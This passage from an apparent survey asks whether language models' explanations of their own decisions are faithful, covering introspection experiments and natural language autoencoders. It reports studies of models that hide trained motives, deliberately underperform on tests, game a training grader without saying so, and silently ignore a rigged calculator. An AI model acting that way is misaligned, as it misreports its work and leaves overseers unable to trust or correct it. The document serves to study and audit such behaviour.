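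Part of the help was also fairly crude, because explanations corrected a tendency to predict a change of answer too often. Without explanations, one predictor, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change in 35% of the cases where the model had kept the same answer. With explanations, it did so in only 18%. The two strongest predictors made this mistake less often even without explanations, which improved their accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

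### False explanations that predict well

An explanation can help people predict a model's behaviour without describing its cause. Suppose the bank's model decides by postcode but falsely attributes its refusals to low income, and that postcode and income point to the same decision in 85 out of 100 related cases. A predictor that relies on the explanation will be right 85 times. If it would have been right 70 times without it, the explanation cuts its errors from 30 to 15, a gain of 50%. That is higher than any of the 18 models scored.

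A false explanation may cite the wrong one of two linked factors, such as postcode and income. Changing only the postcode would expose the error. Some of Mayne and colleagues' pairs do differ in a single feature, but they all come from real records, in which such factors tend to vary together. Realistic cases show how well an explanation works for the people a bank is likely to meet, but they also make this error hardest to catch. Someone who suspects discrimination may need an unrealistic case, in which an applicant's race changes and everything else stays the same.

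The test can also give a true explanation a low score. A model that answers the same question differently on different occasions can't be predicted perfectly. Predicting Qwen 3 32B's most common answer to each question would have scored only 78%. In another of the car dilemmas, GPT-5.2's explanation was that it chose arbitrarily because the instructions required a choice. This may have been accurate, but a test that compares single answers can't confirm it.

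Information that helps a language model predict a model's answers does not necessarily help a person do so. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions that had been altered, for example from whether all birds fly to whether some do. Explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4% but made them much more confident. When language models made the predictions, explanations improved their accuracy by roughly 15 to 30 percentage points on average. Hong and Roth say that an explanation can aid prediction and still be a persuasive story made up afterwards.

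The seven datasets also consist of neat questions with two possible answers, but the causes of a model's behaviour are often stranger. Karvonen and colleagues looked for unexpected behaviour in real conversations with chatbots. In one, a user asked the model Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing a short function that picks a random number. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first input, "max", rounds down, and adds its second input, "min". With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 and made the same sort of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts, which showed that the original names had caused it.

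Karvonen and colleagues then used the results of thousands of such investigations to train models to explain their own behaviour. On new cases, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. This limits Mayne and colleagues' result but doesn't contradict it. A model that judges a patient's record can draw on familiar reasons, such as age or blood pressure, which are often right, but these don't help when the cause is the name of a variable.

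Self-explanations also did poorly in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026). Entity resolution means deciding whether two records refer to the same thing, for instance whether a missed payment belongs to our applicant or to somebody with a similar name. The models' explanations of these decisions were fluent and took little computing, but they were relatively unfaithful. When a model was asked which details had mattered and, separately, what would have changed its decision, its answers often didn't match. Methods that test a model from the outside to see what affects its decisions were substantially more reliable but took far more computing. As a compromise, the paper uses the model's own explanation as a first guess to guide these outside tests.

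### Reports that follow the wording

Models also describe their own condition, for example by telling a user that they are uncertain or frustrated. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) tested whether such reports stay the same when only the wording around a task changes, a property Szeider calls semantic invariance.

Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. They didn't know the task was impossible. With every action, they had to describe their state in words and rate their strain from 1 to 7. They could also use a tool that was described as clearing "accumulated state" and returning the system to a neutral baseline, but only printed a reassuring message.

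After using the tool, the models rated their strain 1.17 points lower on average. The drop ranged from 0.38 points for GPT-5.1 to 1.52 for Gemini. In one example, Claude went from "frustrated" and a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" and a rating of 3, although its submissions were still failing. None of the 200 runs succeeded. A tool that only checked the system's status had much less effect, and none on Claude's ratings. When Szeider kept the soothing description but made the printed message neutral, the drop was as large as before, so the description seems to have caused most of it.

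It is hard to know what a faithful rating would have been, because the soothing text becomes part of the model's input and may change whatever internal state the rating reflects. Szeider accepts this possibility but argues that the ratings would be a poor guide to the model's progress either way. The most telling result came when the instructions told the models to rate only whether their submissions were succeeding and to ignore soothing language. The standard was then clear and nothing had improved, yet the ratings still fell in two of the four models.

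This evidence is about a model's reports of its own state, so it doesn't show that the bank's model would misreport why it refused someone. It does give good grounds to ignore a reply that the model "considered the application carefully" or "felt unsure". The bank could adapt the method to test stated reasons by adding a cheerful sentence about responsible lending to the model's instructions. If the stated reasons changed while the decisions stayed the same, the reasons would depend more on the wording of the instructions than on the decisions.

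### Judging explanations by their usefulness

Since every one of these tests has gaps, some researchers want to assess self-explanations partly by what people can do with them. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that the usual faithfulness tests don't suit language models, because they rely on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg had identified:

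- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. But a language model can give different answers and different explanations when someone asks it the same question twice.
- A model treats similar inputs alike only if it reasons about them alike. But removing a comma can change a language model's answer, so it is unclear which inputs count as similar.
- Each part of the input contributes separately, so a tester can delete a part and see what changes. But a language model may rely on what it learned in training, and may still label a review as positive after someone has removed every positive word.

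Asking for an explanation can also change the decision. If the bank's model would have approved an applicant when asked only for a yes or no, but refuses her when it also has to give reasons, its explanation can at best be true of the refusal.

These objections are strongest against tests that delete words or judge a model by a single run. They are weaker against the prediction test, which Herrewijnen and colleagues deliberately exclude from their discussion. Mayne and colleagues changed up to two features at once, so they didn't have to assume that each one affects the answer independently. When they reworded their instructions in three ways for one model, the gain stayed between 26% and 30%. The objection that a model may answer the same question differently does apply to their main experiment, as the car dilemma shows, but repeating the questions would largely fix that.

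Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that researchers also measure "actionability", meaning how well an explanation helps people make informed decisions and act on them. A hospital, for example, could have a model set out the arguments for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. It wouldn't much matter whether the arguments matched the model's internal reasoning, because the doctor could check them against the patient's test results.

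Our applicant can't use an explanation in that way. She wants to know what led to the refusal so that she can correct or change it, not to weigh arguments about whether she deserves a loan, and she has no independent way to check the answer. If the model cites her missed payment but based the refusal on her postcode, the explanation will seem actionable but lead her to do something useless. Herrewijnen and colleagues largely agree. They describe usefulness as a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute, and say that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". A helpful but false explanation also wouldn't satisfy the European right to an explanation of the procedure "actually applied".

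Another of their suggestions would suit the bank better: the model could word an explanation that comes from another source. The bank could rerun the refused application 30 times with the missed payment and 30 times without it, then test her income and her address the same way. If removing the missed payment turned most refusals into approvals, the model could tell her so in plain language, and a clerk or a second program could check that it had added nothing. Karvonen and colleagues' full investigations, which test 5 to 15 such changes, cost one or two dollars each in computing. At that rate, a bank that refuses 10,000 people a year would spend $10,000 to $20,000, plus the cost of checking the wording.

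## Whether a model can observe its own workings

Asking a model for its reasons would be simpler than rerunning applications if the model could observe what led to its decision. Psychologists have shown that people often can't observe what led to their own decisions, though they usually assume they can.

### Stockings, shovels and sums

In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked passers-by which was the best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, and they cited the quality of the stockings as their reason. Nobody mentioned position, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

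Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are thinking about, but doubted that people can observe the process that leads to a judgement. In their view, a shopper who explains why she chose a pair of stockings draws on a general theory of why people prefer some stockings to others, and a stranger with the same theory would have given much the same explanation.

Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of his brain to treat epilepsy. They showed a chicken's claw to the left half, which controls speech, and a snowy scene to the right half, then asked him to pick matching pictures. His right hand chose a chicken, and his left hand, which the right half controls, chose a shovel. The half of his brain that controls speech had never received the snowy scene, and he explained that the claw went with the chicken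 and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

Neither the shoppers nor the patient were lying. They were confabulating, which means giving an invented account that they sincerely believed.

A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the calculation it performed. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. One process estimated the size of the answer while another, running in parallel, worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens.

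The school method is a valid justification of 95, but the model didn't use it to get the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests this is because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing the sums during training.

### Reports that happen to be right

Introspection here means self-report caused by the internal state it describes. A report can be correct without being introspective. Suppose the bank's model refuses our applicant because of her missed payment and gives that as the reason. The missed payment's effect inside the model may have caused that explanation. But missed payments are also a standard reason for refusing a loan, so the model might cite hers whatever had caused the refusal. The two kinds of report would differ only if something else, such as her postcode,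 had caused the refusal. An introspective report would then name the postcode, while the other kind would still cite the missed payment.

A model has privileged access if it can report some things about itself better than an outside observer of its behaviour could. If Nisbett and Wilson were right, the shoppers had no privileged access to their reasons.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for introspection. The model's report must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The state must affect the report through the model's internal processing, not through text the model has already written, which anyone could read. Finally, the model must in some way register the state before reporting it.

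The last condition is meant for cases where researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to write "love", then ask what it is thinking about. The model replies that it is thinking about love, but it may only be writing the stimulated word at the first opportunity. Asking whether it notices anything unexpected is a harder test, because "love" doesn't answer that question.

### Injecting a concept

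Lindsey turned this into an experiment, which Anthropic first released in October 2025. For the concept of bread, it works as follows:

1. The researchers ask the model to tell them about bread and record its activations just before it replies. They subtract its average activations for other words, which leaves a list of numbers that represents bread.
2. In a new conversation, they tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in some trials. They ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
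3. In some trials they add the bread numbers to the activations at one layer while the model processes the question and writes its reply. In the others they add nothing.
4. A second model grades the reply. To succeed, it must make sense, claim to detect a thought, name the right concept, and make the claim before mentioning the concept.

A model that reports an injection only after mentioning the injected concept could have inferred the injection from its own words. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported that something was odd.

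At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. With no injection, Anthropic's released models made no false claims in 100 trials. This control matters because a model that always answered "yes" would seem to detect every injection. Lindsey also checked whether the injections simply made the model more agreeable, and found that they didn't increase the number of "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose answer was plainly no.

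Even Anthropic's most capable models at the time still usually failed. After an injection of "ocean", one reply was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The model also had to be told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection. A loan applicant's question would be much closer to this general one.

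Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the split-brain case. The researchers showed the model a sentence, wrote an unrelated word such as "bread" as its reply, and asked whether it had meant to say that. It normally called the word an accident. When they had injected the concept of bread while the model was reading the sentence, it more often accepted the word as intended and invented a reason for it. Injecting the concept afterwards didn't have this effect. So the model's answer about its intention depended on an earlier internal state, but it made up its explanation of why it had that intention.

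### Something unusual, probably an apple

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) later repeated the experiment in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, using models that anyone can download. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. Qwen detected 54% of injections at its best layer, counting only coherent replies, but it named the right concept at most 14% of the time at any layer.

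Qwen's wrong answers were common, concrete, pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected, and 3,542 of the 4,733 were "apple". If the model could partly make out the concept, its mistakes should have been close to it, such as "toast" for bread. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people.

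Even the detection is less specific than it sounds. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials that left the activations alone and instead told the model in writing that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, frequently reported these trials as injections too. When the researchers offered a separate answer for manipulation through the text, the models couldn't reliably tell the two apart. This is consistent with the models reacting to anything odd.

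Singh and colleagues also set a stricter standard, close to Lindsey's fourth condition. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew unusually large. The report would be accurate and caused by the internal state, but nothing in the system would represent that state as its own. They argue that current experiments can't distinguish such a rule from real self-monitoring.

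That distinction matters a great deal to the question of whether models are self-aware, but less to our applicant, who could rely on a smoke alarm whether or not it had a concept of smoke. Lederman and Mahowald's result is worse news for her. If a model could truthfully report that "something unusual affected this decision" but then guessed at the cause, she would have nothing to correct.

### What models learn to say about themselves

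*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looked for the source of this ability in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. Before the training that turns it into an assistant, the model claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The developers of another model, OLMo, publish versions from each stage of training, and the false claims disappeared at the stage that used pairs of better and worse replies. Inside Gemma, an injected concept activates one set of features, which suppress another set that produces a default "no". Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits what Lederman and Mahowald found from outside.

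A model that answers "no" by default may be able to detect more than it reports. When the researchers removed Gemma's tendency to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false claims rose from none to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) got a similar increase without altering the model. After Qwen-32B read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false claims rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model's denial that it can observe something about itself is therefore weak evidence that it can't, since the denial may only reflect what its developers trained it to say.

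*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found no such ability in eight downloadable models. Ferrara altered the models' activations and asked them whether anything had changed. They scored 0.5007 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. This may be compatible with the other experiments' results, because the models that did well there were far larger than these eight, which had at most 15 billion weights, and Ferrara used a slightly different method to alter the activations.

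The activations did contain this information, however, because a simple classifier that read them could tell whether Ferrara had altered them, with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. One Qwen model always gave the same answer, but its stated confidence dropped when its activations had been altered. These results support reading activations directly, as tools called natural language autoencoders try to do. They also suggest that training might enable models to report the information. A model that Ferrara trained to do this correctly identified all 100 altered runs, including kinds of alteration that were not in its training, and all 100 unaltered runs.

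### Training a model to explain itself

Detecting an injection is a long way from explaining a decision. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a model to explain its decisions. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with added hints, as in Anthropic's tests, and used the results to train it to say what it would have answered without the hint. For comparison, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same facts about Qwen.

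| Who explains Qwen3-8B | Fully correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B after training | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 8.9% |

The gap between the two trained models is evidence of privileged access, because both learned from the same examples. But it doesn't show that Qwen observes its own workings. Qwen could predict what it would answer without the hint by working through the question again and ignoring the hint. Llama would often get a different answer this way because it is a different model. Singh and colleagues raise this possibility about an earlier experiment with a similar design. Similarly, a person can work out what she would have ordered if the fish had run out by choosing again from the rest of the menu, without any insight into how she chooses food.

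In another test, Li and colleagues trained several models to describe what the features inside Llama-3.1-8B respond to. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, did as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, while a much bigger model from the same family did worse. This suggests that explaining a model well depends more on being similar to it than on being the same model, and that a model's advantage over less similar models in explaining itself doesn't come from access to its own workings.

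The evidence on other tasks is mixed. Karvonen and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison, with almost the same two models, on questions about how changes to real chatbot conversations would alter the replies. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as its own. The advantage may have disappeared because a long, open-ended reply is harder to work through again than a multiple-choice question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cites another negative result, in which models guessed their own temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words) no better than they guessed other models'. But Mayne and colleagues did find that models' own explanations had a small edge over other models' in normalized simulatability gain. The edge appeared even in the Gemma family, which writes no chain of thought before answering, so a private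 reasoning text can't account for all of it.

### Explanations that keep up

Suppose the bank uses a file of last year's cases to train its model to explain decisions, and the model's decisions then change. If the model had only memorised the file, it would still explain last year's decisions.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B. They recorded how the model behaved, then trained it both to explain that behaviour accurately and to keep its behaviour close to the original. Its behaviour still drifted a little. Although the model had never been shown an explanation of its new behaviour, its explanations often matched the new behaviour rather than the old. Among cases where an explanation could be true of only one of the two, they matched the new behaviour in 79% for questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements of Reddit stories, and 63% for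 refusals of users' requests.

In a further test, the researchers trained the model to give particular answers to questions in made-up language, so that it could have no prior opinion about them. They never trained it to explain those answers, but in 90.5% of cases it still correctly predicted how its answers would change if a hint were removed. A version that hadn't learned the answers could only guess.

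They also replaced activations at many points inside the model trained on hints, one at a time, and measured the effect on its answer and on its explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a version trained on explanations alone, without the pressure to keep its behaviour stable. That version also explained its old behaviour better than its new behaviour.

This is the best evidence so far that training can tie a model's explanations to its own decisions. Guo and colleagues state some of its limits. Each model learned to explain one narrow kind of influence, and they don't claim that it is aware of its own thinking. Working through the question again would also keep explanations up to date, since the model would use its current weights. That might be good enough for our applicant. If she asked, an accurate rerun would tell her whether the bank's model would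 have approved her without the missed payment. But it would answer only that question, so she wouldn't learn whether her postcode mattered unless she thought to ask.

### Habits nobody asked about

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to uncover influences on a model that a questioner wouldn't know to ask about. They trained hundreds of copies of a Llama model, giving each a known habit, such as playing down fire risks or always choosing the cheapest home. They then trained a single adapter, a small add-on to the weights, that made each copy describe its own habit in reply to general questions. They hoped the same adapter would work on copies with unknown habits.

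The adapter helped to some extent. AuditBench, a standard test, has 56 models with hidden habits, such as quietly furthering Russia's interests, that their makers trained them not to admit. Given ten guesses per model, an AI investigator found the habit 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next best tool. Even a very small adapter produced much of the effect, which suggests that the information was already in a form the model could put into words.

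The adapter also made models report habits they didn't have, usually ones from the adapter's own training. Shenoy and colleagues applied it to two models that deliberately underperformed on tests. These models reported doing this, or something similar, in 33% of their responses, but similar models that didn't do it also reported it in 15.8% of theirs. At those rates, if 2 models in 100 underperformed on purpose and an auditor took one response from each of the 100, only about 4% of the reports would be true. An auditor could use the adapter's output to decide what to investigate, but the bank couldn't send it to a customer.

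One model in the study had learned dozens of habits, all of which helped raise its score from a program that graded its answers during training. The model reported 16 of 52 habits with the adapter, compared with 2 without the adapter. It never mentioned that it was trying to raise its score. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, it could describe what it tended to do but not why.

### Whether the report shares a cause with the decision

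All of these tests judge a report by comparing it with behaviour. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) examines whether the same internal machinery produces both.

Researchers invented 100 characters with random preferences. Gregor Samsa, for example, might care a great deal about a washing machine's noise and very little about its price. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose between two machines on his behalf, but never told it what he cared about. In separate conversations, they asked it how heavily it weighed each feature. Because the preferences were random, the model couldn't guess the answer from common sense.

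The model learned to choose well long before it could accurately report how it was choosing. Early on, its choices closely matched the characters' preferences, with a correlation of 0.82, but the weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights its choices implied. That correlation later rose to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report accurately.

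The researchers then made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair made good choices for the same new character, but only one described its preferences accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to the choice and to the report, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical patterns. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. The inaccurate models' preferences may have been too late in the network for the reporting process to use. Consistent with this, a smaller model reported its preferences much better when the researchers trained only its earlier layers.

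An auditor could run this comparison without understanding the report, which would help with claims that nobody can check against behaviour. But it can't yet show whether a particular model's report is genuine, because the two groups' scores overlap. Some accurate models scored low. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but don't come from the process they describe.

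### Self-knowledge or a better guess

Whether training gives a model self-knowledge or only makes it guess better probably depends on the task. Guo's and Atkinson's models weren't just guessing from common sense, since their reports matched behaviour that common sense couldn't predict. Karvonen's trained models seem to have learned general facts about how models behave, which another model could learn equally well. Even in the better results, the models may be drawing on stored knowledge about themselves, as a person can know she is bad with names without observing herself forget one.

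An experiment could test whether the bank's model observes its own workings or only guesses at them. Researchers would train two copies of the model on past loans in which postcode and income always pointed to the same decision, steering one copy towards using postcode and the other towards income. The copies would agree on ordinary applications, so an outside observer who saw only those decisions would have to explain both copies the same way. The researchers would then ask each copy for its reasons. If both cited low income, at least one answer would be a guess. If each cited the factor it had been steered towards, the researchers would weaken that factor's influence inside the model and ask again. The answer should change along with the decision if it came from the decision process, and stay the same if it was memorised.

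## Translating a model's internal activity into words

Researchers can read a model's activations and turn them into text instead of asking the model for its reasons. Ferrara's classifier did a little of this, but it could only detect whether someone had altered the activations, and the bank would need something closer to a sentence.

In May 2026 Anthropic released the natural language autoencoder, a tool that produces sentences. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. In this tool the code is ordinary English, so people can read it (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

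### A round trip through English

The method needs three copies of the model under study:

1. The first copy processes some text as usual, and the researchers record its activation at one layer for one fragment of the text.
2. The second copy, the verbalizer, receives this list of numbers in a place where its input would normally contain a word. It writes a description made up of four or five short snippets.
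3. The third copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and produces a new list of numbers.
4. The researchers measure how far the new list is from the original, and adjust the second and third copies to bring the two closer. The first copy never changes.

If h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, the error is the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² over many activations. In other words, the researchers subtract one list from the other, square the differences and add them up. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

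FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

h̄ is the average activation, so the second error is the error from guessing the average every time. Suppose an activation had two numbers, 3 and 5, and the average activation was 1 and 1. Guessing the average would give an error of 4 + 16 = 20. If the reconstructor produced 3 and 3, its error would be 4, and the FVE for this one activation would be 1 − 4/20 = 0.8.

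Training has two stages, because an exact copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word. In the first stage, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write what a language model was probably "thinking about" where each snippet broke off. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. That gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. In the second stage, the verbalizer writes its own descriptions and gets more reward when the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from them more accurately. By the end, the FVE was 0.6 to 0.8.

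### What the score measures

An FVE of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in the activations can be recovered from the English description. It doesn't measure how many of the description's statements are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the error formula doesn't even require the description to be readable.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "low income" whenever the bank's model was relying on a postcode, and "postcode" whenever it was relying on income. The reconstructor would learn the swap and rebuild every activation correctly, so the score would be perfect even though every explanation was false.

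The first stage of training makes this less likely, since both copies start by using words in their ordinary senses, and a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from its early style. The researchers also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the words' meaning. But a consistent swap of income and postcode would probably survive translation.

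Descriptions became more informative as the FVE rose, at least within a single training run. For all three Claude models in the study, they got better at revealing facts that the researchers already knew. But the FVE was a poor guide to which model's descriptions were more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the two smaller models throughout, yet its descriptions did best on four of the five tests.

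Too much training can also make descriptions less useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained the tool on the open model Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds. Reconstruction kept improving, but after the first 100 rounds the descriptions became less informative about how the model had solved a maths problem or when a passage of prose was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may replace this information with details that help more with reconstruction.

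### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

A stronger test is to change a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The description of the model's activation at the line break, before it wrote the second line, mentioned a rabbit.

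The researchers edited that description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "carrots" with "cheese" and "habit" with "house". The reconstructor turned each version into a list of numbers. The researchers added the difference between the two lists to the model's activation at the line break, much as in the concept injection experiments. When the addition was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

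The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled. It may also have just made the word "mouse" more likely, without changing any plan. A second experiment partly addresses this alternative explanation. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and made the matching change to the activation, odd numbers became much more common, although the edit hadn't favoured any particular number.

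Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as evidence that the description captures what the model believes about its situation. Šekrst and Geld accept only that the activation affects the choice. The activation could instead represent the instructions, or a leaning towards certain outputs, and the edit would have the same effect. Their reading is safer, but the difference wouldn't matter much to the bank. If changing "missed payment" to "no missed payments" in a description turned refusals into approvals, the bank would learn something useful about its model, though it could learn much the same thing more easily by editing the application.

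### Replies in Russian

The tool has been most useful when nobody knew what to edit. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the tool's descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, which had looked like the obvious cause of the Russian reply. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

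Researchers looked at five conversations in which the model replied in a foreign language, a different one each time. In all five, the descriptions of the model's internal activity mentioned that language long before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed fixated on the user not being a native English speaker. The researchers guessed that someone had translated the questions in some of the training data into English but left the answers in their original languages. They searched the data and found examples of this.

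This is good evidence because the faulty data exist whether or not the descriptions were accurate. Anthropic also tried the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motive. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI investigator with the tool uncovered the motive in 12–15% of attempts without seeing the training data. With other tools for examining the model's internals, it succeeded less than 3% of the time. The higher success rate is useful to an investigator who can try again and check each lead.

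### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false statements. In the rhyme experiment, one wrongly included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as part of the text. This too is confabulation, though the verbalizer's false statements are about another copy of the model rather than itself.

The researchers can catch false claims about the input by comparing them with the input. Doing this at scale showed them which claims to trust:

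- Claims about the general theme are more often true than claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, the tool got the subject right but named a source that the text never mentioned.
- Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring fragments are more often true than claims that appear once.
- Deleting a true claim usually makes the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one does, but this is too unreliable to settle individual cases.

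*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) gives another reason to be careful with the last of these. In practice, the reconstructor can rely on a claim more or less than the model under study does.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by having another model reward true statements and penalise false ones during the last 50 rounds of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which also avoids false claims.

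None of this directly tests claims about the model's reasoning, because there is no text to compare them with, so the researchers look for other evidence to confirm them. In one test, Opus 4.6 used a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 anyway and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on it. A separate method, which traces how parts of the network influence one another, supported this account.

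Another worry is that the verbalizer might recover the rough text from an activation and then write a sensible comment on it. Its explanation would then be a guess that a well-informed outsider could make from the text alone. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work showing that someone with only the transcript can pass many of the existing tests of such tools.

A fairer test uses models trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared three models that had different secret words but received identical text. At 12–25% of the positions in that text, the descriptions contained the right word for the model being described. Because the text was the same for all three models, the verbalizer must have got the word from the activations.

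A similar control would be to run the tool on an untrained network. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several established methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to photographs of people.

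### Putting questions to an activation

An activation oracle answers specific questions about a model's activations, whereas a natural language autoencoder gives a general description that may not cover what the reader wants to know. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input, together with a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" The training was supervised, meaning that the researchers already knew the right answers. The roughly one million examples included questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that involved predicting the words just before or after an activation.

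The oracles could then find things that were not in their training. They named the secret word in 21% of attempts, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that examined the model's internal activity. But their answers were often wrong, and because nobody had trained them to express doubt, they gave an answer even when they had little evidence for it.

A question can also suggest its own answer. If an investigator had asked an oracle whether Opus 4.6 thought the user was Russian, it could have said yes because that sounded plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording could shift the oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* compared an oracle's answers with an autoencoder's descriptions of the same activations. AI readers found that the two shared only a minority of their concepts.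 Both could still be true, since an activation contains a lot of information, but a bank could end up with two different accounts of one refusal.

More importantly, neither tool is good at answering our applicant's question, whether the bank would have approved her without the missed payment. Karvonen and colleagues, who traced Gemma's mistake to the names "max" and "min", also tested three tools for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders. They gave the tools' output to an AI predictor and asked it whether a certain edit to a conversation would change the model's behaviour. The predictor did no better than with the conversation alone, even after another AI had spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools. When an edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's output included an explicit statement of that causal link only 0.6% of the time.

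Similarly, none of Bazzani and Mossing's improvements made the descriptions better at showing whether a planted, misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suspect that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. A description of the bank model's activity might therefore mention the missed payment, the postcode and the income, which are all in the application anyway, without showing which one led to the refusal.

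### A less ambitious goal

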